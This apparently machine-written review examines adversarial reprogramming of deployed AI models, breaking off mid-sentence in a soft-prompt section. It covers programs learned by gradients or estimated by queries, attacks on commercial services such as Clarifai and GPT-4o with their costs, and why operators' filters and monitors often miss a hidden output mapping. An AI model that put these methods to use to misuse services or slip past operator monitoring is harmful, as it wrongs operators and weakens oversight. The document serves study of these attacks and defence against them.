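# Covert repurposing of deployed AI models: evidence, detection and control

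## What covert repurposing is and what an operator can observe

Covert repurposing means using a deployed AI model for a task that its operator (the company or person running it as a service) did not intend or permit, in a way the operator cannot easily notice. The user changes the model's inputs, how its outputs are interpreted, or in some cases the signals that pass through it while it runs, but not its stored parameters.

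Image classifiers are the simplest example. Suppose a company offers a service that takes a photograph and returns one of 1,000 labels, many of them animals. A user has pictures of small squares and wants to know how many squares are in each. The user pastes each picture into the middle of a larger image, fills the border with a pattern that looks like coloured noise, and submits it. The user then reads the returned label as a number, so "white shark" means three and "ostrich" means ten. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, did this with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They named the technique adversarial reprogramming, and the name is still used. They call the border, which is the same for every picture, the program. From the answers alone, the operator can tell only that a customer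 sent images and received animal labels.

### The composition formula

Write x for the user's own data, here a picture of squares. The repurposed model is then

h(f(g(x))).

The function g, the input change, turns the user's data into something the model accepts, in this case by pasting the squares into a larger image and adding the program. The function f is the frozen model, whose weights stay fixed while something around it changes. The function h, the output mapping, translates the model's original outputs into answers to the new task. Here it is a ten-line table that assigns a label to each answer from "one" to "ten", such as "ostrich" for "ten".

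Both outer functions come in several kinds. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a survey built around the same composition, distinguishes input changes that add a pattern to the data, join extra material onto it, or transform it in some other way. A person may write the change by hand, or an optimiser may learn it from examples. No output mapping is needed when the model's answer already has the right form. Otherwise, the mapping can be a rule that extracts part of a text, a table that pairs old labels with new ones, or a weighted sum over all the model's output scores.

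The formula is more generous than it looks, in two ways. Nothing in it stops g from doing all the work. A user could count the squares at home and send a photograph of a shark whenever the answer was three, and the formula would hold, though the model would be a mere relay. For repurposing to be worth anyone's trouble, f has to do a good share of the computing. Elsayed and colleagues show that this rules out very simple models. In a linear model the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it splits into one part that depends on the data and another that depends on the program:

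output = v₁·x + v₂·θ,

where θ is the program and v₁ and v₂ are fixed weights. The program contributes the same constant whatever the data. It can push the model towards one answer every time, but it cannot alter how the model treats x. Only a model in which data and program interact, as they do in a deep neural network, can take on a new task this way.

The other difficulty is that ordinary prompting also fits the formula. Ye and colleagues note that a written instruction placed before a question is an input change, and the language model that answers is frozen. Whether anyone has done anything wrong therefore depends on the system's intended purpose, the use for which a provider or operator supplies it, rather than on the mechanics. A photo classifier has a narrow purpose, and counting squares falls outside it. A general-purpose chatbot has a very wide one, which covers many strange uses.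 The same technique can therefore be repurposing on one service and ordinary use on another.

### Inside the model, and who can reach it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that define the chain. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, which are discarded once it has produced its output. To process text, the model first replaces each word or piece of a word with a list of numbers, called its embedding, from a stored table. Gradients measure how much the output would change if any one number in the input or the weights changed slightly. Someone who can compute gradients can improve a program step by step instead of guessing. Elsayed and colleagues learned their program this way, adjusting the border while leaving the weights unchanged.

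Images are already numbers, so a person who can upload a picture can set almost any value they like. Text in a chat window is more restricted, because users can enter only words and each word has a fixed embedding. Soft prompts are sequences of learned number vectors placed before the input. They need not match any real words, and nobody can type them, so using them requires an interface that accepts vectors directly.

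Routes of repurposing therefore depend on how deep the user's access goes.

| What the user can reach | What this adds | Route it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text or image queries, with only the final answer returned | Sending chosen inputs and reading outputs | Running a finished program, writing instructions, trial-and-error search, reading a second meaning into answers |
| Output scores | The model's probability for each possible label or word | Search guided by the scores, and output mappings that weigh many scores together |
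| Input vectors | Supplying embeddings directly | Soft prompts |
| Activations, with the ability to change them | Altering the computation while it runs | Activation steering, which adds a vector to the internal activations |
| Weights | Computing gradients, and often keeping a copy | Learning programs, soft prompts or steering vectors efficiently |

The top row is query-only access and the bottom row is full access. Most customers of the strongest models are at or near the top. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) states that users can access the most powerful generative models only by querying the provider's servers, which sometimes also return output probabilities.

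The usual terms, black-, grey- and white-box access, describe these levels of access less precisely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses grey-box for any limited view of a system's inner workings and notes that the degree of access varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. That difference is decisive for repurposing, because a user who can only observe activations cannot use them to steer the model. Users also don't have to gain the levels of access in a fixed order. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Such a user could steer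 activations without having the weights.

The table shows that query-only access does not provide gradients, but this does not make it safe, because finding a program and running one have different requirements. Elsayed and colleagues had the model's parameters when they learned their programs, but running a learned program only requires adding a stored pattern to each picture and looking up the label that comes back. If a service runs a model whose weights are public, someone can learn a program on a private copy and run it on the service. If the weights are secret, there are weaker substitutes. Casper and colleagues list attacks that transfer from another model, and searches that use no gradients, among the techniques that need only queries. How well either works for repurposing would have to be tested.

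### What the operator can watch

The user holds x, g and h. The operator receives g(x) and returns f(g(x)), but never handles the original data x, the output mapping h or the final answer h(f(g(x))). Anything the operator might notice must therefore come from g(x), f(g(x)) or the model's internal computation.

Stateless monitoring judges each request or output by itself, and much routine filtering works this way. A single input may reveal repurposing, since a grid of squares inside a border of noise would look odd to a person who saw it. But services receive many odd images, and people look at few of them. Elsayed and colleagues also hid both the data and the program inside a normal-looking picture, with some loss of accuracy. Single outputs give an operator less evidence than single inputs.

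Stateful monitoring examines each request together with earlier ones from the same account or group of accounts. It can detect patterns that appear only across multiple exchanges, such as the same border on thousands of images. It requires the operator to keep records and to link accounts that one person controls.

The remaining source is the model's internal activations, which not every operator can access. Many businesses deploy a model that another company built and hosts. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what such a business can examine after an incident: logs, the prompts in force, document stores the model draws on, and traces of the actions and tool calls an AI agent made. The list does not include the base model's weights or training data. The business can study its traffic closely, but it must rely on the supplier to check the model's internals,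 and the supplier may know little about what the business meant the system to do.

Whether repurposing is covert therefore depends on what the operator observes. The squares in their noisy border are fairly conspicuous to an operator who opens the images, but one who reads only the outputs would not see them. A claim that a method escapes notice means little unless we know which of these things the operator was watching.

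### Why a harmless output can carry an answer

"Ostrich" is one of the 1,000 permitted labels. It is not offensive, dangerous or malformed, so there are no grounds for an output filter to block it. Its second meaning is defined in the table h, which the user wrote and never sent, so an operator cannot recover the table by examining the word.

A single label chosen from 1,000 can carry up to about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), more than the 3.3 or so needed to report a count from one to ten. Longer outputs can carry far more.

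An operator could compare the output with the input and notice that a picture labelled "ostrich" contains no ostrich. But the ImageNet models in the 2018 work put the right label first on only about 76 to 80 per cent of ordinary test photographs, so a single wrong label is weak evidence of repurposing. A thousand uploads that all receive one of the same ten labels would be stronger evidence, though these ten are fish and birds, and an aquarium's photographs might produce a similar pattern. The pattern is also fainter if the output mapping assigns several labels to each answer. Inputs, outputs and history together hold more evidence than outputs alone, but the evidence is statistical, and an operator who acts on it will sometimes accuse an innocent customer.

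### What repurposing is not

The US standards institute NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Vassilev's presentation on the subject lists four goals an attacker may have, which are to disrupt access to a model, to make its output incorrect, to learn about its training data or parameters, and to misuse it by deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use. Repurposing does not fit any of these goals well.

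Covert repurposing is closest in technique to attacks that cause errors. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, like a sticker that makes a self-driving car react to a stop sign that is not there. The attacker either chooses a particular wrong answer or accepts any wrong answer. A user who repurposes a model wants correct answers to a different question, across many inputs, and does not know them in advance. The label "white shark" is wrong under the original task, but that error is incidental to what the user wants.

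People who seek forbidden content from a chatbot want text that the provider bans. This is misuse in Vassilev's sense, and an output filter can check for the banned text. Repurposing may involve no banned output. Making an image classifier count squares, for example, breaks no content rule, and a classifier that accepts any image has no technical restriction to get around. Misuse and repurposing overlap when the hidden task is itself banned. Elsayed and colleagues warn of both theft of computing, as when a photo service is made to solve the puzzles that keep automated accounts off websites, and work that violates the provider's ethical rules.

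Copying a model also differs from repurposing it because someone who extracts its parameters, or enough of its behaviour to train an imitation, no longer needs the service, while someone repurposing the model still does. Both can require the same access, however. Charnock and colleagues warn that output scores can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, so an operator who withholds scores may be guarding against both. Credential theft is also distinct from repurposing, since a thief with someone else's account key may ask the model to do what it was built to do.

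### Parasitic computing and weird machines

The idea of borrowing a machine's work through its normal interface is older than modern neural networks. Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated it on the internet in *Parasitic computing* (2001). Computers that exchange data online detect damage in transit by adding up the contents of each message and comparing the total with a number sent alongside, the checksum. The researchers constructed messages in which that sum tested a candidate solution to a logic problem. Freeh's *Computing with the TCP checksum* explains that if the candidate was correct, the sum matched, and the web server accepted the message but returned an error notice because it was not a valid request. If the candidate was wrong, the sum did not match, and the server discarded the message without replying.

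The composition is the same as before, with g packing a sum into a message, f checking it, and h interpreting a complaint as a yes. Silence could mean either a no or a lost message, so the sender had to repeat questions, and Freeh put the overhead at several hundred times the benefit. Scientific American's *'Parasitic Computing' Can Use Your PC When You're Not Looking* reported that the team described the work as only a proof of concept. A neural network improves the ratio of benefit to overhead because one short request can trigger an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the improvement is not always enough. A few lines of ordinary code can count squares with less computation than any ImageNet classifier, so covertly using someone else's model is worthwhile only when it does something the user could not do as efficiently alone.

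Computer security has a related idea called the weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes attackers who send crafted input that makes a program run pieces of its own code in combinations its developers never planned. These pieces act like the instructions of an unplanned computer inside the target, and the crafted input is that computer's program. On this view, a working attack proves by demonstration that the target can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

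*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defines the notion precisely. The definition starts with the machine the developer intended, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Real software imitates that machine on a general-purpose processor. Some of the processor's states represent intended states, and others are steps between them. The rest have no meaning in the design, and these are the weird states from which an attacker computes. Dullien applies the definition to two versions of the same small password server and shows that an attacker who can flip one bit of memory can exploit one version but gains nothing from the other.

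Elsayed and colleagues compare reprogrammed networks to weird machines, but note that the user never gains control of the host computer. I think the comparison also breaks down because a reprogrammed classifier doesn't enter a weird state. When it labels ten squares "ostrich", it performs the same arithmetic as on any photograph, and nobody ever specified what it should return for squares in a noisy border. Dullien's password server does have a specification, which one version satisfies and an attacker can make the other violate. The classifier has only an intended purpose, found in the operator's mind or the terms of service, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

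## Experiments that reprogram image and text classifiers

A user who wants a classifier to do a new job has to train a program for it, because there is no bug to exploit. Elsayed and colleagues worked out how to do this in 2018, with full access to the models they targeted. Other researchers then extended the method to text and to commercial services that return only answers.

### Training a program

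In the square-counting experiment each picture measured 36 by 36 pixels and held between one and ten white squares on a four-by-four grid. The researchers put it in the centre of a 299-by-299 image. The frame around it, about 264,000 numbers over three colour channels, was the program. They wrote it as

θ = tanh(W ⊙ M),

where W is a grid of adjustable numbers as large as the whole image, and M is a mask with 0 where the small picture sits and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry, which leaves the centre blank. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, the range the networks expect for pixel values. The mask is a convenience: the researchers cleared the centre only so that people could see the program and the picture separately.

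They chose the output mapping before training and never changed it. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the counts one to ten, in order. Training then looked for the W that minimised, over many pictures,

−log p(ℓ(y) | x̃ + θ) + λ‖W‖².

Here x̃ is the small picture in an otherwise blank full-size image, y is the correct count, ℓ(y) is the ImageNet label assigned to that count, and p is the probability the frozen network gives that label. The first term is close to zero when p is close to one, and grows as p falls. The second term penalises large values in W to keep the program from overfitting the training pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

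Each training step ran a batch of framed pictures through the network, computed the gradient of this loss with respect to W, and adjusted every number in W slightly to reduce the loss. For the counting task, the researchers ran 60,000 to 100,000 steps on four graphics processors.

### Results on six ImageNet networks

The team trained a separate program for each combination of network and task. Besides counting, the tasks were reading handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and sorting small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on each of these two tasks.

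| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% |

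The counting scores are the highest in the table but the least informative, because the program had almost certainly been trained on every picture in the test. Placing at most ten squares on a grid of sixteen positions gives only 58,650 different pictures, and the researchers sampled 100,000 for the test and more than a million for training. MNIST is a fairer test because its test digits are separate from its training digits. Accuracy on the two sets was nearly equal.

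Shuffling the pixels destroys any resemblance between a digit and a photograph, yet four of the six networks did slightly better on shuffled digits than on normal ones. So reprogramming doesn't depend on the new data looking like the old. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest this, because the networks scored worst on those images even though they are photographs, the closest of all to what the networks were built for. Elsayed and colleagues could not say whether a frame is too limited for this task or whether their training had failed to find a good one.

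They also tested adversarial training, a standard defence that adds deliberately altered images to a network's training data so that small alterations no longer fool it. An Inception V3 network trained this way still read digits with 97.52 per cent accuracy when reprogrammed, against 97.53 per cent for the ordinary version. They suggest that the defence fails because it prepares a network for small changes to familiar images, whereas a program can make changes of any size to data of any kind. The hidden program described earlier also read digits, with some loss of accuracy.

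Networks with random, untrained weights were mostly hard to reprogram, scoring between 10 and 45 per cent on digits, perhaps only because badly scaled weights make training harder. ResNet V2 50 was the exception, reaching 93 per cent untrained. For that network, at least, a high score when trained is weak evidence that the program used anything the network had learned about photographs.

### Text classifiers

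A frame of noise has no direct equivalent in text, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) used a substitution table instead. For each position in the user's text, the table maps five neighbouring words or letters to one word from the target classifier's vocabulary. One experiment used a classifier built to sort questions by type to sort surnames by language. The table turned the letters of "Hong" into "sport cremat substance university is off", which the classifier labelled as a question about an entity. The output mapping then translated "entity" to Korean.

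With full access, the researchers still could not train directly on word choices, because choosing a word is all or nothing and provides no gradient. During training, they instead fed the target a weighted blend of words and gradually sharpened the blend until a single word dominated. They also trained programs without access to the weights, using only the label the target returned, though they assumed that the attacker knew the target's vocabulary. In that version, they drew words at random, with probabilities set by the table's current values. A correct final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made the choices that led to rewards more likely.

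The experiments covered fifteen combinations of target and task, with three kinds of network, and every program did better than guessing. Programs trained with full access to the network reached accuracies between 83.5 and 99.7 per cent. Those trained using only its output labels reached 68.6 to 95.0 per cent, and this method needed careful tuning to work at all.

This paper is more useful than most because Neekhara and colleagues examined whether the attacker needed the target. They trained a simple one-layer classifier to represent what an attacker could run at home. It scored 71.5 per cent on surnames, 83.8 per cent on questions and 74.8 per cent on the mood of Arabic tweets. Programs trained with full access to the target always beat it, but three of the fifteen trained from labels alone did not. Full-size classifiers trained for each task did better still, at 99.9, 98.3 and 88.8 per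 cent, so an attacker willing to train one would not have needed the target.

Much of the accuracy can also come from the substitution table itself. The surname table has roughly 400,000 entries, and its choices already depend on the user's data. Three of the targets were film-review classifiers repurposed to judge Arabic tweets. Two of them scored 86.8 and 87.0 per cent, and the same architectures with random weights scored 84.0 and 84.3, so training on film reviews added less than three percentage points. Training mattered far more for the third, which scored 88.3 per cent while its untrained counterpart did no better than guessing. Likewise, one surname classifier sorted questions with 95.2 per cent accuracy when trained and 28.2 per cent when untrained.

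### Estimating gradients from queries

A user with query-only access to an image classifier can't compute gradients, but can estimate them if the service returns scores. The obvious way is to change one number in the program, measure how the loss changes, and repeat for every other number. The program has more than 200,000 numbers, so one training step would take more than 200,000 queries per picture.

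Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, instead nudged all the numbers at once in a random direction. If the loss fell, that direction was a good one, and the size of the fall indicated how good. Averaging over q random directions gives the estimate

ĝ = (d/q) Σⱼ [(L(W + βuⱼ) − L(W)) / β] uⱼ,

where L is the loss, d is the number of adjustable values, β is a small step size, and each uⱼ is a random direction of length one. Each picture in a batch takes one query for the current program and one for each nudge, so training costs

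steps × pictures per step × (q + 1)

queries. In their laboratory tests on brain scans q was 25 and each step used 20 pictures, or 520 queries per adjustment. A smaller q is cheaper but makes the estimate noisier, and accuracy was poor at 15.

Their output mapping assigned several ImageNet labels to each diagnosis and averaged those labels' scores to get the score for the diagnosis. For instance, the labels for three kinds of fish could together stand for autism. Choosing labels that the network already tended to return for a given diagnosis, instead of choosing them at random, added about three to five points.

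### Medical images and commercial services

Tsai and colleagues chose medical tasks because labelled medical images are scarce. They used networks trained on ImageNet to identify autism from maps of brain activity, grade eye disease from retinal photographs, and distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion. On ResNet 50, a standard network, programs trained using only queries scored 70.3, 79.3 and 81.7 per cent on the three tasks, while programs trained with full access to the network scored 73.0, 80.5 and 82.1 per cent. On all the networks they tried, estimating gradients instead of computing them never lowered the score by as much as three points.

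They also reported beating fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a model, which changes its weights. The autism comparison overstates their method's advantage, because fine-tuning reached only 52.9 per cent, barely above chance. Their method beat an earlier specialised system, which had reached 69.4 per cent, by about one point.

They then attacked real services. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered one model that flags drugs, gore and nudity, and another that separates safe from unsafe images. The researchers turned the first into an autism classifier with 67.3 per cent accuracy, using 23,800 queries that cost $23.04. The second, which returns scores for only two labels, reached 65.7 per cent for about the same price. Microsoft's Custom Vision service lets customers train a model without seeing its weights. The researchers used it to train a traffic-sign classifier,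 then repurposed that model to classify autism with 10,230 queries, which cost $20.46. Accuracy was about 68 per cent (the paper gives both 67.8 and 69.15).

These runs were very short. The training set held 930 brain scans, and 930 times 11 is exactly 10,230, so the Microsoft experiment passed through the data once. At 20 scans per step, that is fewer than 50 adjustments, compared with the tens of thousands that Elsayed and colleagues made. It is surprising that so little training achieved anything.

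The results were modest, though. The autism test set contained only 104 people, so each person counts for almost a percentage point and the differences between services mean little. On eye disease, Clarifai's content filter reached 72.8 per cent accuracy for $31.68, while a network that the researchers trained from scratch on twice as many images scored 73.4 per cent. The experiment showed that an outsider could repurpose a commercial service for an unrelated task at little cost. The researchers measured only accuracy and cost, so it is unknown whether either company noticed.

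### Query-based reprogramming in 2026

One variant of the search shifts every number in the pattern up or down at random, queries the model with that pattern and with one shifted the opposite way, and bases its estimate on the difference, so each estimate needs only two queries. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which uses this variant as a baseline, notes that the estimates can be noisy and that smoothing successive steps makes them more stable. *ZOMP* (2026) applies query-based search to prompts for models that handle both images and text.

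The most direct test on recent services is less encouraging for an attacker. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried the 2020 method and a 2023 refinement on three targets: LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images; GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024; and a current Clarifai classifier. The task was to sort satellite photographs into ten types of land, with 16 labelled examples of each. Dollar figures include the cost of classifying 8,100 test images.

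| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 40.1% | 59.4% ($14.60) | not possible |
| Query-based program, 2020 method | 34.1% | 59.1% ($72.20) | 68.1% ($48.10) |
| Query-based program, 2023 refinement | 39.4% | 60.1% ($101.00) | 72.1% ($67.30) |
| Program trained with full access | 91.3% | not possible | not possible |

Spending up to $86 on training queries raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the programs lowered LLaVA's accuracy. Clarifai's service, which returns labels from a fixed list and cannot take written instructions, was as vulnerable to reprogramming as its predecessors were in 2020.

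Zhang and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o result to robustness. In one of their examples, the model's written answer mentioned the pattern added to a flower photograph and still identified the flower. They may be right, but the result could also come from how they obtained scores, which was by asking GPT-4o to write down its confidence in each class. If a slight change to the image leaves the written number unchanged, the estimated gradient is zero, even if the change affects the model's internal computation. The LLaVA results also suggest that the search method is the problem. A program found using gradients raised that model from 40 to 91 per cent, so effective programs exist and the query-based methods failed to find them.

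In further experiments in the same paper, the gap between the two kinds of access was far larger than the three points of 2020. Across ten tasks on a standard image classifier, programs trained with full access averaged 56.8 per cent, the 2020 method 20.4 and its refinement at best 34.8. Some of those tasks have hundreds of classes, while the medical tasks had at most seven, but the gap was just as wide on the ten-class satellite photographs. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to get the best results from the old one, though they used its recommended settings. The 2020 method also needed 1.7 billion queries over the ten tasks, which would have cost well over a million dollars at the rate of roughly a dollar per thousand that Clarifai charged in 2020.

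Query-based reprogramming still works on at least one narrow image classifier sold as a service, at modest accuracy. It had almost no effect on the one leading general-purpose model tested, and none of the tests covers a service newer than GPT-4o. That failure may not matter to an attacker, because a model like GPT-4o will sort satellite photographs for anyone who asks. A learned program is only worth having for a task that the provider would refuse or that words can't describe, and none of these experiments included such a task.

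### Learning from a service once

The rival method, AReS, sends each training image to the service once and records the scores. It then trains one new layer on top of a freely available image model so that this local model's scores resemble the service's. Finally, it learns a program for the local model, where exact gradients are available, without contacting the service again. The satellite task took 160 queries. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with GPT-4o as the service, at a cost of about 30 cents, and 83.2 per cent with Clarifai.

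AReS needs few queries to produce a classifier, but the finished classifier does not use the service. The service only supplies some training data, so AReS is closer to copying a model than to repurposing one. An operator trying to detect it would see only 160 unaltered satellite photographs, whereas query-based training repeatedly sends the same pictures with slightly different patterns.

With CLIP, an open model that matches images to descriptions, standing in for the service, AReS reached 85.7 per cent. The local model reached 80.1 per cent when trained on the same 160 images without any service, so the service contributed 5.6 percentage points. Both query-based methods did worse than the local model, at 77.3 and 73.3 per cent. The order changed only when data were very scarce. With four examples of each land type, the 2023 query-based method scored 69.3 per cent, AReS 66.1 and local training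 59.7. This is one of the few results in this literature where an attacker would have done better by continuing to use someone else's model.

### Reprogramming as ordinary adaptation

Most people who now work on reprogramming use it to adapt a trained model, often one they downloaded, that they have too little data or computing power to retrain, rather than to attack one. Ye and colleagues describe how the field came to make use of a weakness in neural networks. The sensitivity to inputs that lets an attacker fool a network also lets its owner redirect it to a new task. The number of values to train depends mainly on the size of the new task's inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on the size of the model.

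In *Adversarially Reprogramming Pretrained Neural Networks for Data-limited and Cost-efficient Malware Detection*, Chen, Li and Wu (2022) turned an ImageNet classifier into a malware detector for cases where samples are few. Chen (2024), in an overview of the field called *Model Reprogramming*, claims that the technique beats both fine-tuning and training from scratch in many applications. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, a program trained with full access to CLIP lowered CLIP's accuracy on food photographs from 85.9 to 81.6 per cent.

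Recent work even questions whether the program is necessary. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, left the input pattern untrained and put all the effort into the output mapping. They passed each labelled example through the frozen model once and recorded the complete list of scores, 1,000 numbers for an ImageNet network. For each new class c they computed the average list μ_c, and for all classes together a matrix Σ describing how scores vary within a class. A new image with scores z goes to the class with the highest value of

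zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. The rule is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. It gives most weight to differences between classes that are large compared with the ordinary variation inside them. This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936, with an adjustment that keeps Σ stable when examples are few.

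The new method averaged 69.1 per cent accuracy on twelve tasks with a small ImageNet network when every method used images of the same size. The strongest earlier approach, which trained an input pattern and a linear mapping together for 200 passes through the data, averaged 60.8 per cent. On versions of CLIP with 16 examples per class, the new method raised the average from 71.4 to 77.2 per cent. Training for the flower classification task took 17 seconds, compared with nearly two hours for the closest competitor.

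The same small network sorted CIFAR-10 photographs with 86.9 per cent accuracy without a trained program, well above the 59 to 69 per cent that Elsayed and colleagues got from larger networks in 2018. The later team enlarged the photographs to full size, which must have helped, but a good part of the earlier shortfall probably came from tying each class to one arbitrary label and ignoring the other 990.

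House numbers photographed from the street were an exception. Reading the scores alone gave 60.6 per cent accuracy, and training an input pattern for 20 passes raised this to 84.7 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that digits are so unlike the network's original categories that its scores don't separate them until the input changes.

The success of plain score-reading should worry operators, because someone using a hosted classifier this way would send ordinary pictures with no learned frame around them, then compute the second task's answers from the scores on their own computer. The method does need the full list of scores. AReS also did worse with less output. On the satellite task with CLIP as the service, its accuracy fell from 85.7 to 70.7 per cent when it received only the top label without a score.

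Adaptation and misuse differ only in their intended purpose, so even a monitor that recognised reprogramming perfectly could not distinguish one from the other.

### Small tasks and missing comparisons

These experiments rarely test whether an attacker would gain more computation than the attack uses. Reading MNIST digits is a beginner's exercise that runs on a laptop, so an attacker would gain little more by stealing computation for it than for counting squares. The six ImageNet networks came from a public library, so anyone could have downloaded and run them openly. Elsayed and colleagues also needed four to eight graphics processors to train their programs, and as many as 300,000 steps for CIFAR-10. Someone with that equipment could have trained a better CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch. The attack saves computation overall only if the program handles enough queries for the total savings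 to exceed the computation used in training, and nobody has calculated how many queries that would take.

The medical experiments come closest to a case where repurposing someone else's model would be worthwhile, because the attacker has little data and the target model might supply knowledge that the data can't. Even there, repurposing had little or no advantage over good alternatives. In the most careful comparison with local training, from 2026, the query-based attack usually did worse than local training with a free model and the same 160 images.

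The demonstrations still show that a frozen classifier can perform an unrelated task, and that an outsider can arrange this through a commercial interface. They fall far short of establishing that attackers can covertly extract valuable work from a deployed model. Testing that claim would require a task the attacker can't do nearly as well without the model, a fixed budget for both the attack and the honest alternative, and an operator who is monitoring the traffic. The classifier experiments only partly meet the first two conditions, and none of them includes a monitoring operator.

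## Experiments with soft prompts in language models

A soft prompt is a few learned vectors placed in front of the embedded text. It is the closest equivalent in language models to the learned border on a picture. It can do things that real words apparently cannot.

### Training a soft prompt

For a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words) and a soft prompt of m vectors, the model reads the sequence

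[e₁, …, e_m, Emb(x₁), …, Emb(x_L)],

where Emb(x₁) is the stored embedding of the first token and each e is a free vector of the same size. The free vectors can start as random numbers or, as *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes, as the embeddings of a real piece of text. The frozen model then reads many examples of the new task. For each one the loss is

−log p(y | e₁, …, e_m, x),

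where y is the correct answer. Training follows the gradient of this loss, as it did for the border on a picture, and *SoftSkill* (2026) notes that it requires full access to the model, even though the weights never change.

Each position in a text prompt must hold a token from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, there are 2⁹⁰ possible six-token prompts, with no continuous path between them for gradient descent to follow. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in the space of possible vectors. A soft prompt can use any vector in that space, including those between token embeddings or far from all of them.

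The method dates from 2021. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant called it prompt tuning, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that they matched the performance of full fine-tuning. Hambardzumyan and colleagues published a similar method called WARP, for Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming, a name that reflects its debt to the image experiments. According to the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), they also learned a vector for each class label, so training produced the output mapping as well as the input change.

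### Adapting a network to one coin

It is hard to study what a soft prompt can make a frozen large language model do, because nobody knows the best possible answer or exactly what the model learned in training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, avoided both problems by training small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network received only the flips, so it had to learn to estimate the bias as the sequence went on.

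The researchers used a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM. The transformer is the design behind current language models, while the LSTM is an older design that reads one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They froze each trained network and searched for a six-position prefix that would make it specialize in predicting a single coin of bias 0.2. They tried all 64 possible prefixes of real tokens, each a sequence of six flips. They also trained a soft prompt, with 128 free numbers per position (768 in all), on 256,000 sequences of 50 flips from the target coin. They then compared each network's accumulated loss on new sequences with that of a predictor that knew the true bias.

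Laplace's rule explains why six real tokens fall short. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best prediction after h heads in n flips is that the next flip will be heads with probability

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

A well-trained network comes close to following this rule, and it treats a prefix of real flips as observed data. Under the rule, a prefix of six tails gives heads a probability of 1/8 (0.125), and one with five tails and one head gives 2/8 (0.25), so no prefix of six real flips gives 0.2.

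Getting the starting value right is the smaller problem, since three tails alone would give exactly 1/5. The larger problem is that each new flip changes the prediction. A specialist in this coin should predict 0.2 whatever happens next, but a network that has seen three tails and then a head predicts 2/6, or about 0.33. The prediction stays nearly constant only after a long history. For example, 19 heads in 98 flips give 20/100, and one more head raises that only to 21/101, or about 0.21. Real tokens could therefore make the network predict like a specialist, but they would need roughly sixteen times as many positions.

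With a soft prompt of six learned vectors, both networks matched the ideal predictor for 50 flips, the length used in tuning, and lost only a little accuracy by 200. No other kind of prefix achieved this, including learned prefixes with two free numbers per position instead of 128. The networks' activations suggest a possible reason. They varied mainly along two directions, one tracking the number of flips so far and the other the ratio of heads to tails. A real flip can add only one to the count, but the learned vectors pushed the transformer's activations well outside the range that real flips produce. The resulting state may work like the memory of a long, consistent series of flips, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

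### A mixture of two coins

In the second target, which looks only slightly harder, each sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. The coins' probabilities of heads were 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal prediction for heads starts at 1/2 and soon moves close to one of these values. After seven heads in ten flips, the 0.8 coin is 256 times as likely as the other, so the ideal prediction is about 0.80. Laplace's rule gives 8/12, or 0.67.

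Here no prefix achieved ideal predictions. The soft prompt improved them but left a clear gap, and lengthening it from 6 to 25 vectors hardly helped. Retraining all the weights closed the gap. In the transformer, so did LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. The networks were therefore capable of the task, even though no prefix could get them to do it.

Genewein and colleagues explain the difference by treating a prompt as evidence. A network that learns to predict sequences from many sources approaches

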